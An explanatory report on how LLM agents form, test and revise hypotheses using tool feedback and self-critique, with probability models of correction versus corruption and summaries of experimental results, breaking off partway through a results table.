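# Hypothesis-verification-replanning loops in LLM agents: when tool feedback corrects a wrong first guess, and when it does not

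## What the loop does, step by step

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent combines such a model with software that lets it act, for example by running a command, searching the web, reading a file or clicking a button. Many agents work in a loop. The agent forms a hypothesis, its current answer to what is true or what is causing a problem, and uses tools to gather evidence. It compares the evidence with what the hypothesis predicts and changes its plan if the two disagree. People use such agents to repair software, trace faults in online services and do research. The loop is attractive because a wrong first guess should do little harm as long as later evidence can overturn it.

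### The agent, its tools and its trace

The model only writes text. To act, it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, a user asks for failing tests to be fixed. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It requests the relevant files, then an edit and a second test run, and all three tests pass. It then writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop.

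Nothing in this basic cycle checks that the final message is true. A developer can cap the number of turns or the cost, but otherwise the model decides when the work is done. Afoud and Wu (2026) object in *VReAct* that the usual design gives one model four jobs: choosing a strategy, choosing each action, formatting it, and judging whether the result is good enough.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "scaffold" and "harness" as synonyms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government, uses "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for added tools and memory. This report uses "scaffold" for both. Reid and colleagues use "plans" to mean that an agent produces outputs that would count as planning if a person produced them. "Notices" and "blames" can be read the same way.

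The full record of a run is its trace. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write it as

τ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, r_T, a_T, o_T),

where o₀ is what the agent sees at the start and each later step adds some recorded reasoning r, an action a and the observation o that came back. The agent selects its next action from the goal and the trace so far. A wrong guess at step 2 therefore does not vanish when contrary evidence arrives at step 9. Both sit in the same text, and the model has to weigh one against the other.

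### Six steps from a wrong guess to a changed plan

In an invented example, response times for an online shop's checkout service rise from 0.2 seconds to four seconds, and an agent has to find the cause. It sees slow database queries in the log and hypothesizes that the orders table lacks an index, the lookup structure that lets a database find rows without reading the whole table. It plans to build the index, measure response times and close the incident.

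The hypothesis is wrong. A brief network fault made some requests fail, and the customers' apps automatically sent them again. The extra traffic overloaded the service, so more requests failed and were sent again. The database is slow because it has several times its usual work. Six things have to go right for the agent to get from its first guess to this explanation and act on it.

The agent must choose a discriminating test, one whose result is likely under one hypothesis and unlikely under its rivals. For example, it could run one of the slow queries on an idle copy of the database. If the index is missing, the query will still be slow, but if retries are the problem, it will finish in milliseconds. Reading more of the slow-query log would not help, because an overloaded database produces the same entries as a missing index. An agent that fails at this step can seem diligent, as it reads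 more logs, finds more slow queries and becomes more confident. At worst, it builds the index based on the log alone. This is premature acceptance, which means settling on a hypothesis before running any test that could have refuted it. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, includes a real case in which an agent wrote a test for a software fault, but the test crashed on the faulty code before any of its logic ran. The test would have failed on any version from before the repair, whatever the fault was.

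Then the agent has to obtain the evidence. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) distinguishes acquisitive actions, which fetch missing evidence, from transformative actions, which reorganize badly represented evidence, and probing actions, which produce evidence that doesn't exist yet. For the shop, these might be fetching the traffic log, regrouping it by request number so that repeats show up, and running the query on the idle copy. Any of these can fail. The copy may be out of reach, or the log may be cut off after a hundred lines. When permission rules block a call in Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. The agent fails at this step if it carries on as though the test had taken place. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) read through 50 failed runs of a question-answering agent built on the model PaLM-540B and attributed 23% of the failures to searches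 that returned nothing useful, from which the agent had trouble recovering.

Suppose the query on the idle copy takes four milliseconds. The agent must now notice the discrepancy between what its hypothesis predicts and what the evidence shows. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes this comparison of actual with predicted outcomes as part of what closes the loop. The agent can compare them only if it has made a prediction. If it never worked out that the query should be slow on the copy, it may record the four milliseconds, remark that the copy is healthy, and go back to its index.

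It is also hard to tell from outside when an agent has noticed an error. Duan and colleagues collected 1,259 traces of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, and marked 1,403 errors in them. The agents recovered from 725, but in 172 of those recoveries the trace never showed the agent recognising the error. The recovery rate of about half does not apply directly to wrong hypotheses, because the errors include slips such as typing an airport code into the browser's address bar, which are easier to see than a mistaken diagnosis.

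A discrepancy shows that something is wrong but not what. To correct a wrong guess, the agent has to attribute the discrepancy to its hypothesis, though other explanations are always possible. The copy might hold less data than the live database, or it might have kept the answer in memory from an earlier query. An agent that accepts one of these explanations without checking it keeps its index and loses the best evidence it had. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and blame a correct hypothesis. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote tests for its own Python code. When the code failed those tests, it was still correct 40% of the time on one set of short programming problems and 59% of the time on another. An agent that blamed its hypothesis for every discrepancy would have discarded much correct work.

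The fifth requirement is a better hypothesis to replace the missing index. The agent might propose a second missing index or a server that is too small, which would both explain a slow database but are wrong here. It has to consider that the traffic itself is abnormal. Shinn and colleagues isolated this step in a small experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt. It still solved 60% when it had tests to run but no written explanation of each failure, because the tests caught errors but the repairs did not address them. With the explanations added, it solved 68%, a difference of four problems.

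Last, the agent must change the plan. It can write in its trace that retries are the cause and still build the index because that is the next item on its list. The survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recovery, which repairs the object or operation at fault, from replanning, which revises the remaining steps because a condition has changed. Running the index command again after an error message is just a retry and counts as neither. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) uses a check after each subgoal to decide whether to go on, try again or replan. When replanning, the model either continues from the last subgoal that succeeded or discards the plan and starts over. In the shop example, the agent should start over, since every remaining step depended on the index. The new plan would make the apps wait longer between attempts and limit how often they try.

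A pass through the loop succeeds only if all six steps succeed. If each step has a 90% chance of success and the steps are independent, that happens about 53% of the time. The agent can make further passes, but only if it has not already closed the incident.

### Self-critique and the grades of external feedback

Asking the agent "are you sure about the index?" prompts self-critique, in which the model judges and revises its own output without new information from outside. Running the query on the idle copy provides external feedback. Self-critique may catch a contradiction or an arithmetic error, but it will not reveal the retries if the model has no traffic figures. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier findings that prompted self-correction is unreliable without external feedback, and that model judges favour their own answers.

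Using a second model as a judge adds an opinion but no measurement. This can help when the judge knows the subject, but *Trust but Verify* (2026) found that a verifier model's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge.

Kinds of external feedback differ in how much a favourable result can establish. The strongest kind comes from a sound verifier, a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, as judged by a fixed formal standard. The usual example is the proof checker Lean, but even its guarantee is narrow. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that Lean checks the proof, while the statement being proved may still be the model's own wording and not what the user meant. The paper also argues that diagnosis in the open world has no fully formal standard, which means that no sound verifier exists for the question of why the shop is slow.

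Next is a partial test suite, which runs a program on a finite number of cases. A pass establishes only that those cases work. Afoud and Wu point out that a fixed check misses any error its rule does not express. Such false acceptance is common enough to matter. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two studies of repairs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. In one, 12.75% of 251 repairs by an agent running GPT-4 were wrong but passed the tests. In the other, which covered three systems, 7.8% of the repairs that passed were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests and examined 100 repairs that had passed the old tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

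Stricter tests can cause the opposite error, rejecting correct repairs. In *SWE-ABS*, the strengthened tests for 53 of 500 tasks required details specific to the reference solution, so they could reject a valid repair. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore scores agent-written tests on whether they accept correct repairs and reject wrong ones, across 619 tasks.

Instrument readings, such as a response time, a count of requests or a screenshot, are weaker evidence than the test suite. A reading shows what was true at one place and moment, but not why. It is still more reliable than the agent's own account. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by writing that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

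A retrieved document is the weakest grade of evidence for a question like the shop's, because it shows only that somebody wrote it. A web page about missing indexes may match every symptom but describe a different system. For settled general facts, a good document may be all the agent needs.

This order applies to confirming a hypothesis, but refuting one can take much less work. A query time of four milliseconds on a faithful copy of the database is enough to rule out the index hypothesis.

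### History: ReAct, Self-Refine, Reflexion and CRITIC

The design dates from 2022 and 2023, and its early versions differ mainly in what they fed back to the model. In ReAct, the model alternates written thoughts with actions, and each action returns an observation, such as the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page. ReAct scored higher than reasoning without tools at checking claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but slightly lower on questions that need several facts (27.4% against 29.4%). *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later argued that the gains on household-task games came from the close resemblance between the tasks and the worked examples in the prompt, not from alternating thoughts with actions. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, criticised it and rewrote it, with no outside feedback.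 GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all improved markedly in style, but by at most 0.2 points in mathematics. In 94% of the mathematics cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gains in mathematics exceeded five points.

Reflexion gives the model a verdict on a whole attempt, such as pass or fail. The model writes a short account of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. In the question-answering trials, the verdict came from a comparison with the reference answer, so it identified failures with certainty, which is seldom possible in real use. On a simulated shopping site, the agent showed no sign of improvement after four attempts, and its reflections helped little. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives the model search results or a program's output, which the model uses to write a critique and then a revision.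 On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT's exact-match score rose from 51.8% to 62.0% with web search, but only to 55.2% when the model had to supply the evidence from memory.

### Kinds of evidence

Those early comparisons report final scores, which don't show where a failed run went wrong. Other kinds of evidence reveal more about the loop. Probability models calculate the effect of repeated checking from an agent's assumed error rates, so their results depend on the accuracy of those rates. Controlled experiments run the same model with and without feedback, which can show that the feedback caused a gain, but most use short tasks with known answers. Experiments that plant a wrong hypothesis or a false tool result can test single steps because the experimenter knows where the error is, though an agent may treat a planted error differently from one of its own. Traces of agents at work contain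 natural errors in realistic tasks, but they record only what the agent wrote and did, with no second run that changes one thing for comparison.

Trials of redesigned loops can be hard to interpret. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) required a research agent to state its degree of belief in each hypothesis and link every change to a piece of evidence. The agent never overturned a hypothesis whose initial degree of belief was above 0.7. The record of beliefs alone does not show whether these hypotheses were good or the agent did not test them rigorously.

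## What probability theory says about repeated checking and revision

### What a single test can do

Suppose the agent investigating the slow checkout service gives its missing-index hypothesis a probability of 0.7 and the retry hypothesis 0.3. Bayes' rule is the correct way to update these probabilities given new evidence. The agent multiplies each one by a likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, and rescales the results to add up to one.

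Slow queries in the log are likely either way. Say that a missing index would produce them with probability 0.9 and a flood of retries with probability 0.8. The index hypothesis then moves to

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.63 / 0.87 ≈ 0.72.

Now suppose that the agent, starting again from 0.7, switches off the automatic retries for a few minutes and response times return to normal. That result has a probability of 0.9 if retries are the problem and only 0.1 if the index is missing, so the index hypothesis drops to

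(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.21.

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. The ratio is 9 to 8 for the slow queries, so they hardly support the index hypothesis even though they fit it very well. It is 1 to 9 for the test with retries off. If response times had stayed high, the same test would have raised the probability of the index hypothesis to 0.95.

An agent that keeps reading the log can make its estimate worse. If it counts ten slow queries as ten independent observations, its probability for the index hypothesis rises to 0.88, and switching off the retries afterwards lowers it only to 0.46. All ten slow queries came from one overloaded database, so nearly all of the added confidence comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly.

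A good test can also fail to correct the agent. Suppose the agent decides that a lull in traffic might explain the normal response times, and therefore sets their likelihood under the index hypothesis at 0.5 instead of 0.1. The index hypothesis then ends with a probability of 0.56, still ahead of its rival. Bayes' rule also distributes probability only among the hypotheses the agent has thought of, so if retries are not among them, no test result can raise their probability above zero.

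### One revision: correction against corruption

Studies of revision seldom record degrees of belief, but they can record whether each answer was right before and after revision. Let p₀ be the share of answers that are right beforehand. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the corruption rate, γ, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Only c matters when the first hypothesis is wrong, but a loop that revises every hypothesis without first identifying the wrong ones also puts the right ones at risk.

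After the revision, the right answers are those that were right and survived, p₀(1 − γ), plus those that were wrong and became right, (1 − p₀)c. Subtracting p₀ gives the change in accuracy:

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ.

Revision therefore helps only if

c > γp₀ / (1 − p₀).

The first equation follows from counting and holds for any set of answers scored by the same rule before and after revision. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) spells out a consequence of the second. For revision to improve accuracy, the correction rate must be more than 3 times the corruption rate when 75% of the initial answers are right, and more than 19 times when 95% are right. In the 95% case, a corruption rate above about 5.3% means that revision lowers accuracy even if it corrects every error.

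Reitich had two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solve 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again after reading the other's worked solution. Llama 3.2, given Mistral's solutions, corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (c = 0.395) but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones (γ = 0.272), and its accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674. Even correcting all 81 errors would not have made up for the 114 spoiled answers. Mistral, given Llama 3.2's solutions, corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers (c = 0.804) and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones (γ = 0.058), and its accuracy rose from 0.346 to 0.852. Mistral had far more errors to correct, and the solutions it read came from a much more accurate model.

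The same correction rate can accompany a large gain in accuracy or a loss. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested self-critique and found that Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers, on different sets of questions. The smaller model started at 17.4% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. It gained 25.5 points even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had few right answers to lose. The larger model started at 89.3% on yes-or-no reading questions and lost 1.1 points, although it changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones.

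Before-and-after scores are not enough to calculate how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it changes right answers to wrong ones. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before criticising its own work and 183 right afterwards. Reitich shows that GPT-4 could have corrected any number of its wrong answers, from none to all 9.

The same model's c and γ can also change with the prompt. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when the request also contained material that Mistral had written to help. In a separate test, a model picked one of four candidate answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems, with the original answer listed first. When the list was shuffled, the model chose a different answer from the original more often, which raised the estimated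 correction rate from 0.255 to 0.349 but also the corruption rate from 0.017 to 0.084.

The rates also change with the mix of tasks. Reitich used average rates from earlier arithmetic problems to predict Mistral's accuracy on new ones. The predictions were within 0.8 points on average when the new set had the same mix of simple and deeply nested problems, but the average error grew to 7.1 points when the set contained only one depth of nesting. Using separate rates for each depth reduced that error to 3.8 points. Likewise, an agent's correction rate on routine incidents may not reliably predict its chance of correcting itself on an unusual one.

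### Many rounds

Suppose that the agent revises every answer again and again, with the same two rates each time. Accuracy after the next round is then

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − γ) + (1 − pₜ)c = c + (1 − c − γ)pₜ.

It stops changing when gains and losses balance, that is, when (1 − p)c = pγ. Solving for p gives the limit

p* = c / (c + γ).

Subtracting p* from both sides of the previous equation shows that each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − c − γ, so that

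pₜ = p* + (1 − c − γ)ᵗ(p₀ − p*).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in different notation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Their "critique score" CS is c, and their "confidence level" CL is 1 − γ, so their limit, CS / (1 − CL + CS), is c / (c + γ), and their convergence factor, CL − CS, is 1 − c − γ. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived the same two expressions in *MarkovScale*.

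The starting accuracy does not appear in the limit. With c = 0.3 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 0.3 / 0.35 = 0.857 and each round removes 35% of the remaining distance:

| Rounds of revision | Starting at 0.60 | Starting at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.749 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 0.787 | 0.883 |
| 5 | 0.827 | 0.868 |
| Limit | 0.857 | 0.857 |

With the same error rates, a loop raises accuracy that starts below the limit and lowers accuracy that starts above it. Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, which is correct only if accuracy starts below it. Individual answers keep changing even once accuracy reaches the limit. In each round, about 4.3% of all answers go from wrong to right and another 4.3% go from right to wrong, so whether a particular answer is right at the end depends partly on when the loop stops.

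Accuracy approaches 1 only if the corruption rate is zero. A checker that recognises every right answer and protects it from revision would make that rate zero. With c = 0.3 and a starting accuracy of 0.60, accuracy would then reach 0.933 after five rounds. Yang and colleagues simulated this case by freezing each answer as soon as it was right, and accuracy rose towards 100%, as the formula predicts.

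All of this assumes that c and γ stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues tested this assumption on eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight sets of questions. They estimated the rates from a single round, and the resulting predictions closely matched accuracy over five actual rounds. For Llama3-8B, they also set the starting accuracy at values from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same level each time. Wang and colleagues compared predicted and actual final accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on five sets of mathematics problems. The average error was 2.88 points. Three of the predictions were off by no more than 0.1 points, so the other two were off by about seven points on average.

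These results come from conditions that favour the formula. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the model saw only its latest answer in each round, so earlier rounds could influence the next one only through that answer. An agent usually reads its whole trace, including rejected hypotheses and the arguments for them. Two agents that hold the same wrong hypothesis may therefore have quite different chances of dropping it, depending on what else is in their traces.

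Errors also differ in how easy they are to correct, so the correction rate can fall from round to round even when the chance of fixing any particular error stays the same. Suppose half of the wrong answers can never be fixed and each of the others has a 0.6 chance of being fixed in each round. On average, revision corrects 30% of the wrong answers in the first round, 17% of the remaining ones in the second, and 8% in the third, because fixable errors make up a smaller share of those that remain.

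Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, measured a decline of this kind. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, repaired its own solutions to GSM8K problems for five rounds. Its correction rate fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth, and its accuracy rose from 0.740 to 0.875. If the first-round rates of c = 0.423 and γ = 0.020 had held, accuracy would have reached about 0.94. Most of the gain came in the early rounds, and the formula overestimated the gain from the later ones.

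Constant rates also cannot produce a steady rise followed by a steady fall. Wu and colleagues produced this pattern by cutting the first drafts short, which left easy repairs to make, and then corrupting the problem statement given to the repairer from the third round on. Accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.87 in two rounds and fell to 0.12 by the sixth. This decline was induced deliberately, but an agent faces a similar change in conditions when a misleading tool result enters its trace partway through a run. The formula is therefore useful for judging whether revision can help at given rates, but unreliable for predicting the result of a later round, such as the tenth.

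### Stopping when a checker accepts

Many loops do not run for a fixed number of rounds. The agent proposes an answer, a checker accepts or rejects it, and the loop ends at the first acceptance. Suppose each proposal is independent of the others and right with probability 0.3, and that the checker accepts right proposals 95% of the time. If it also accepts 30% of wrong ones, the probability that an accepted answer is right is

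(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.30) = 0.285 / 0.495 ≈ 0.58.

With a false-acceptance rate of 2%, the figure is 0.285 / 0.299 ≈ 0.95.

Allowing more rounds does not make an accepted answer more trustworthy with either checker, because every round uses the same kind of proposal and the same kind of check. Extra rounds only make it more likely that the checker accepts an answer. Within five rounds, the lenient checker accepts an answer 97% of the time and the strict one 83% of the time. If runs that end without an answer count as failures, the agent succeeds in 56% of runs with the lenient checker and 79% with the strict one.

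False rejection does less harm here. If the strict checker accepted only half of the right proposals, an accepted answer would still be right 91% of the time, although the agent would need about twice as many attempts. The difficulty of the task matters more. When only one proposal in twenty is right, an answer accepted by the checker with 2% false acceptance and 95% correct acceptance is right just 71% of the time. A checker's approval is therefore least reliable on problems where agents usually guess wrong, which are the problems where they most need its help. A false acceptance rate of 30% is not pessimistic for a language model judge, since those that Wu and colleagues measured accepted between 36% and 88% of wrong answers.

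Retries are often not independent, because an agent whose trace contains a wrong diagnosis may propose it again in other words. In the extreme case, the agent gets 30% of problems right on every attempt and the other 70% wrong on every attempt, while the lenient checker makes a fresh random error each time. After one round, 58% of accepted answers are right, as before. But each further round gives the same wrong answers another chance to be accepted. After five rounds only 34% of accepted answers are right, and with unlimited rounds the figure falls to 30%, the same as with no checker. Even with the checker that has a 2% false acceptance rate, the figure falls from 95% after one round to 82% after five.

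If the model keeps giving the same answer and the checker always gives that answer the same verdict, retrying changes nothing, as with rerunning an unchanged test suite on an unchanged program. The share of accepted answers that are right stays at 58%, and just over half of the problems never get an accepted answer.

Independence between checks is just as valuable. If the lenient checker runs three times on each proposal, with independent errors, and the proposal must pass all three checks, false acceptance falls from 30% to 2.7% and an accepted answer is right 93% of the time. But if the three checks share a misreading of the problem, the second and third add little.

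### A rule for when to stop

In the stopping calculation, every proposal is a fresh attempt, and in the calculation for many rounds, the agent rewrites one answer with no checker. An agent that repairs a plan after each rejection relies on a checker and also rewrites its earlier answer. Wu and colleagues describe such a loop with four numbers: the checker's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, and the repairer's c and γ. Their method, VRR-Stop, estimates these from repeated verdicts and at most 300 labelled examples of plans before and after repair.

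In each round, the checker votes eight times on the current plan. Bayes' rule turns the votes into a probability b that the plan is right. One more repair would change that probability by

(1 − b)c − bγ,

and the loop repairs the plan only if this is positive, which means that b must be below c / (c + γ). The threshold is the same quantity as the many-round limit.

The main trial used 500 GSM8K problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as solver, checker and repairer. To make repair risky, Wu and colleagues gave the repairer a corrupted copy of each problem while the checker kept the original. In one problem, a charge applied every 10 minutes, and the first solution correctly gave $75, but only four of the eight votes accepted it. The repairer's copy said 17 minutes instead, so the repairer produced a tidy derivation of $40, which six votes accepted.

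In this setting c was 0.320 and γ was 0.786, so repair makes sense only if the current solution has less than a 29% chance of being right. About 70% of first solutions were right. The checker was measured to accept 36% of wrong solutions and reject 18% of right ones. At those error rates, four favourable votes out of eight lower the chance that a first solution is right from 70% to 27%, which is just low enough to repair. With five favourable votes the chance is 75%, and the loop should stop.

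Repairing every plan for five rounds lowered accuracy from 0.700 to 0.116. VRR-Stop scored 0.722 with an average of 0.72 repairs per problem. Most of this 60.6-point difference came from the damage done by compulsory repairs. Compared with making no repairs, VRR-Stop gained 2.2 points (95% interval: −0.4 to 4.8). Stopping at the first plan with a majority of favourable votes scored 0.690.

Oddly, the same rule also did worse, at 0.694, when Wu and colleagues replaced the estimated error rates with the true ones. The errors in the estimates must have happened to help, so the small lead over simpler methods is weak support for the four-number model. Assuming constant rates would have given a prediction of about 0.29 after five compulsory repairs, far above the 0.116 that Wu and colleagues observed.

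| Setting (GSM8K) | No repair | Five compulsory repairs | VRR-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct problem statement | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, corrupted copy for repairer | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3-8B, corrupted copy for repairer | 0.803 | 0.057 | 0.223 |

With an uncorrupted problem statement, repair rarely did damage, and five compulsory rounds scored three points higher than the cautious rule. In the Llama-3-8B test, the checker accepted 39% of right plans and 36% of wrong ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether a plan was right. VRR-Stop estimated the checker's false-rejection rate at 8%, when the true figure was 61%. It therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of error and sent many right plans for repair.

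For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a cruder rule that keeps the existing plan unless a new one beats it by at least five votes out of eight. With Llama-3-8B, the rule scored 0.793, almost as high as leaving the plans unchanged. On the uncorrupted problems it scored 0.810, because it also rejected useful repairs.

### Error rates in a working product

These rates are rarely measured in deployed products. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports them for Leni, a business-analysis agent made by Dastidar's company, on 400 spreadsheet tasks in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook, LibreOffice recalculates every formula, and a small model trained for the purpose compares the resulting values with what the task required. If the small model flags a discrepancy, Claude Opus 4.6 tries to fix it.

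Dastidar describes the loop with four rates. The catch rate, d, is the share of errors that the checker flags, and the fix rate, r, is the share of flagged errors that the agent then repairs. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct work that the checker flags, and the breakage rate, b, is the share of those false alarms that end with the correct work damaged. (Dastidar writes the catch rate as c, and b here has nothing to do with the probability in VRR-Stop.) If s is the chance that a step is right before checking, the chance afterwards is

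s(1 − fb) + (1 − s)dr.

This is the same as Reitich's accounting, with c = dr and γ = fb. Splitting the correction rate into the rate of noticing an error and the rate of repairing it shows which of the two limits a loop.

The loop ran on 397 of the tasks, and 40 of the workbooks contained errors. The checker flagged 8 of these (d = 0.20), and the agent repaired 6 of the 8 (r = 0.75), for an overall correction rate of 0.15. The checker flagged none of the 357 correct workbooks, which puts f below about 1% with 95% confidence. Because there were no false alarms, even this low correction rate produced a net gain of 6 tasks, or 1.5 percentage points.

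The main weakness was in detecting errors. Repairing the other two flagged workbooks would have added half a point, while catching and repairing the 32 missed errors would have added eight points. Recalculation gave the checker accurate values, but the checker still had to recognise when a value did not match the request. In terms of the shop example, the agent ran the test but overlooked the discrepancy.

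Dastidar also had Claude Opus 4.6 check its own workbooks in place of the small model, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This may be because a model that misunderstands a request when editing tends to misunderstand it again when checking. But the comparison was a single run, and the small model had been trained differently, in addition to not having written the workbooks. A test with another large model that had not written the workbooks could separate the two explanations.

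In principle, such checks should matter more in long tasks, where errors compound. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed 60% of the time. If every step had a check with the catch and fix rates from the spreadsheet trial and no false alarms, all ten would succeed 65% of the time. Dastidar looked for this effect in GAIA, a set of questions that require long sequences of tool use, and estimated that checking contributed about one point there, no more than on the spreadsheets. The estimate depends on rough internal figures for the agent without the loop, so the prediction about long tasks remains untested.

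## Experiments in which the model criticises its own answers

In Dastidar's spreadsheet trial, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed fewer failed tasks when it checked its own workbooks, even though it could read the recalculated values. A model that only critiques its own answer gets no new evidence, so any gain has to come from reasoning it could have done the first time. Most of the self-critique experiments use questions with known answers.

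### Early results, 2023 and 2024

The early experiments, on models long since superseded, were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again in light of the review. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's correct answers fell from 191 to 183 after one review, as mentioned earlier, and to 178 after a second. When the researchers used the answer key to send only wrong answers back for review, the total rose to 195. GPT-4 was not shown the correct answers, but it could no longer change the 191 it already had right.

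Even gains made with an answer key can overstate a model's ability to correct itself. On CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key. Replacing its wrong answers with up to two random guesses among the remaining options would have raised the score to about 88%. Without the key, a single review cut the score to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues think that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking for a review makes the model more likely to pick a different one.

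Huang and colleagues also found that some reported successes disappeared under a fairer comparison. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers, using nine responses per problem, they scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. On a constrained-writing task from the Self-Refine work, the feedback prompt had described the requirements more fully than the original prompt did. When they moved those details into the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

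Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in Blocksworld, where a plan must rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 wrote a plan, criticised it and tried again until it approved a plan or had used 15 rounds. It solved 40 problems with a single attempt at each, 55 with self-critique, and 88 when VAL, a program that checks plans exactly, replaced it as the critic. In the self-critique runs, GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid.

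That figure overstates how often the critic passes any one bad plan. The loop ends at the first approval, so a bad plan that the critic wrongly approves becomes final, while one it rejects is revised and seldom ends up among the final plans. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 accepted 64 (19%) of the 345 invalid plans among the 500 Blocksworld plans it checked. At that error rate per check, many bad plans can get through over several rounds.

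Stechly and colleagues split self-critique into three parts: deciding whether an answer is right, writing the critique, and using the critique to produce a better answer. They replaced or removed these parts one at a time. They tested the model on Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld (the same task with the words disguised), the Game of 24 (four numbers must combine to make 24) and graph colouring (connected points must have different colours). The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100.

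| Task | One answer | Self-critique, up to 15 rounds | Majority vote of 15 | Up to 15 guesses with a sound verifier | Up to 25 guesses with a sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 14 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 42 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 14 |

In the last two columns, GPT-4 answers the same question repeatedly, without critique and without seeing its earlier attempts, and the verifier stops the process when an answer is right. On every task except Blocksworld, 25 guesses did better than a 15-round loop that passed the verifier's error messages back to GPT-4.

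Self-critique failed differently in graph colouring than in Blocksworld. The critic rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop discarded most of its correct answers and went on to produce worse ones. The critic's written comments also cited connections that were not in the graph. A sound verifier would neither reject correct answers nor accept wrong ones, but an agent diagnosing the slow shop doesn't have one. Without a verifier, an agent with 15 guesses can only choose the most common one, and doing so solved at most two more problems.

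### Tasks on which a second look helps

More recent results depend heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on six benchmarks and found that self-critique raised the pooled score on every one. The gains were largest on SAT, which asks for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the formula clause by clause. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has no comparable check. The correction rate c and corruption rate γ below are calculated from the counts they report.

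| Model | SAT accuracy | c | γ | HLE accuracy | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
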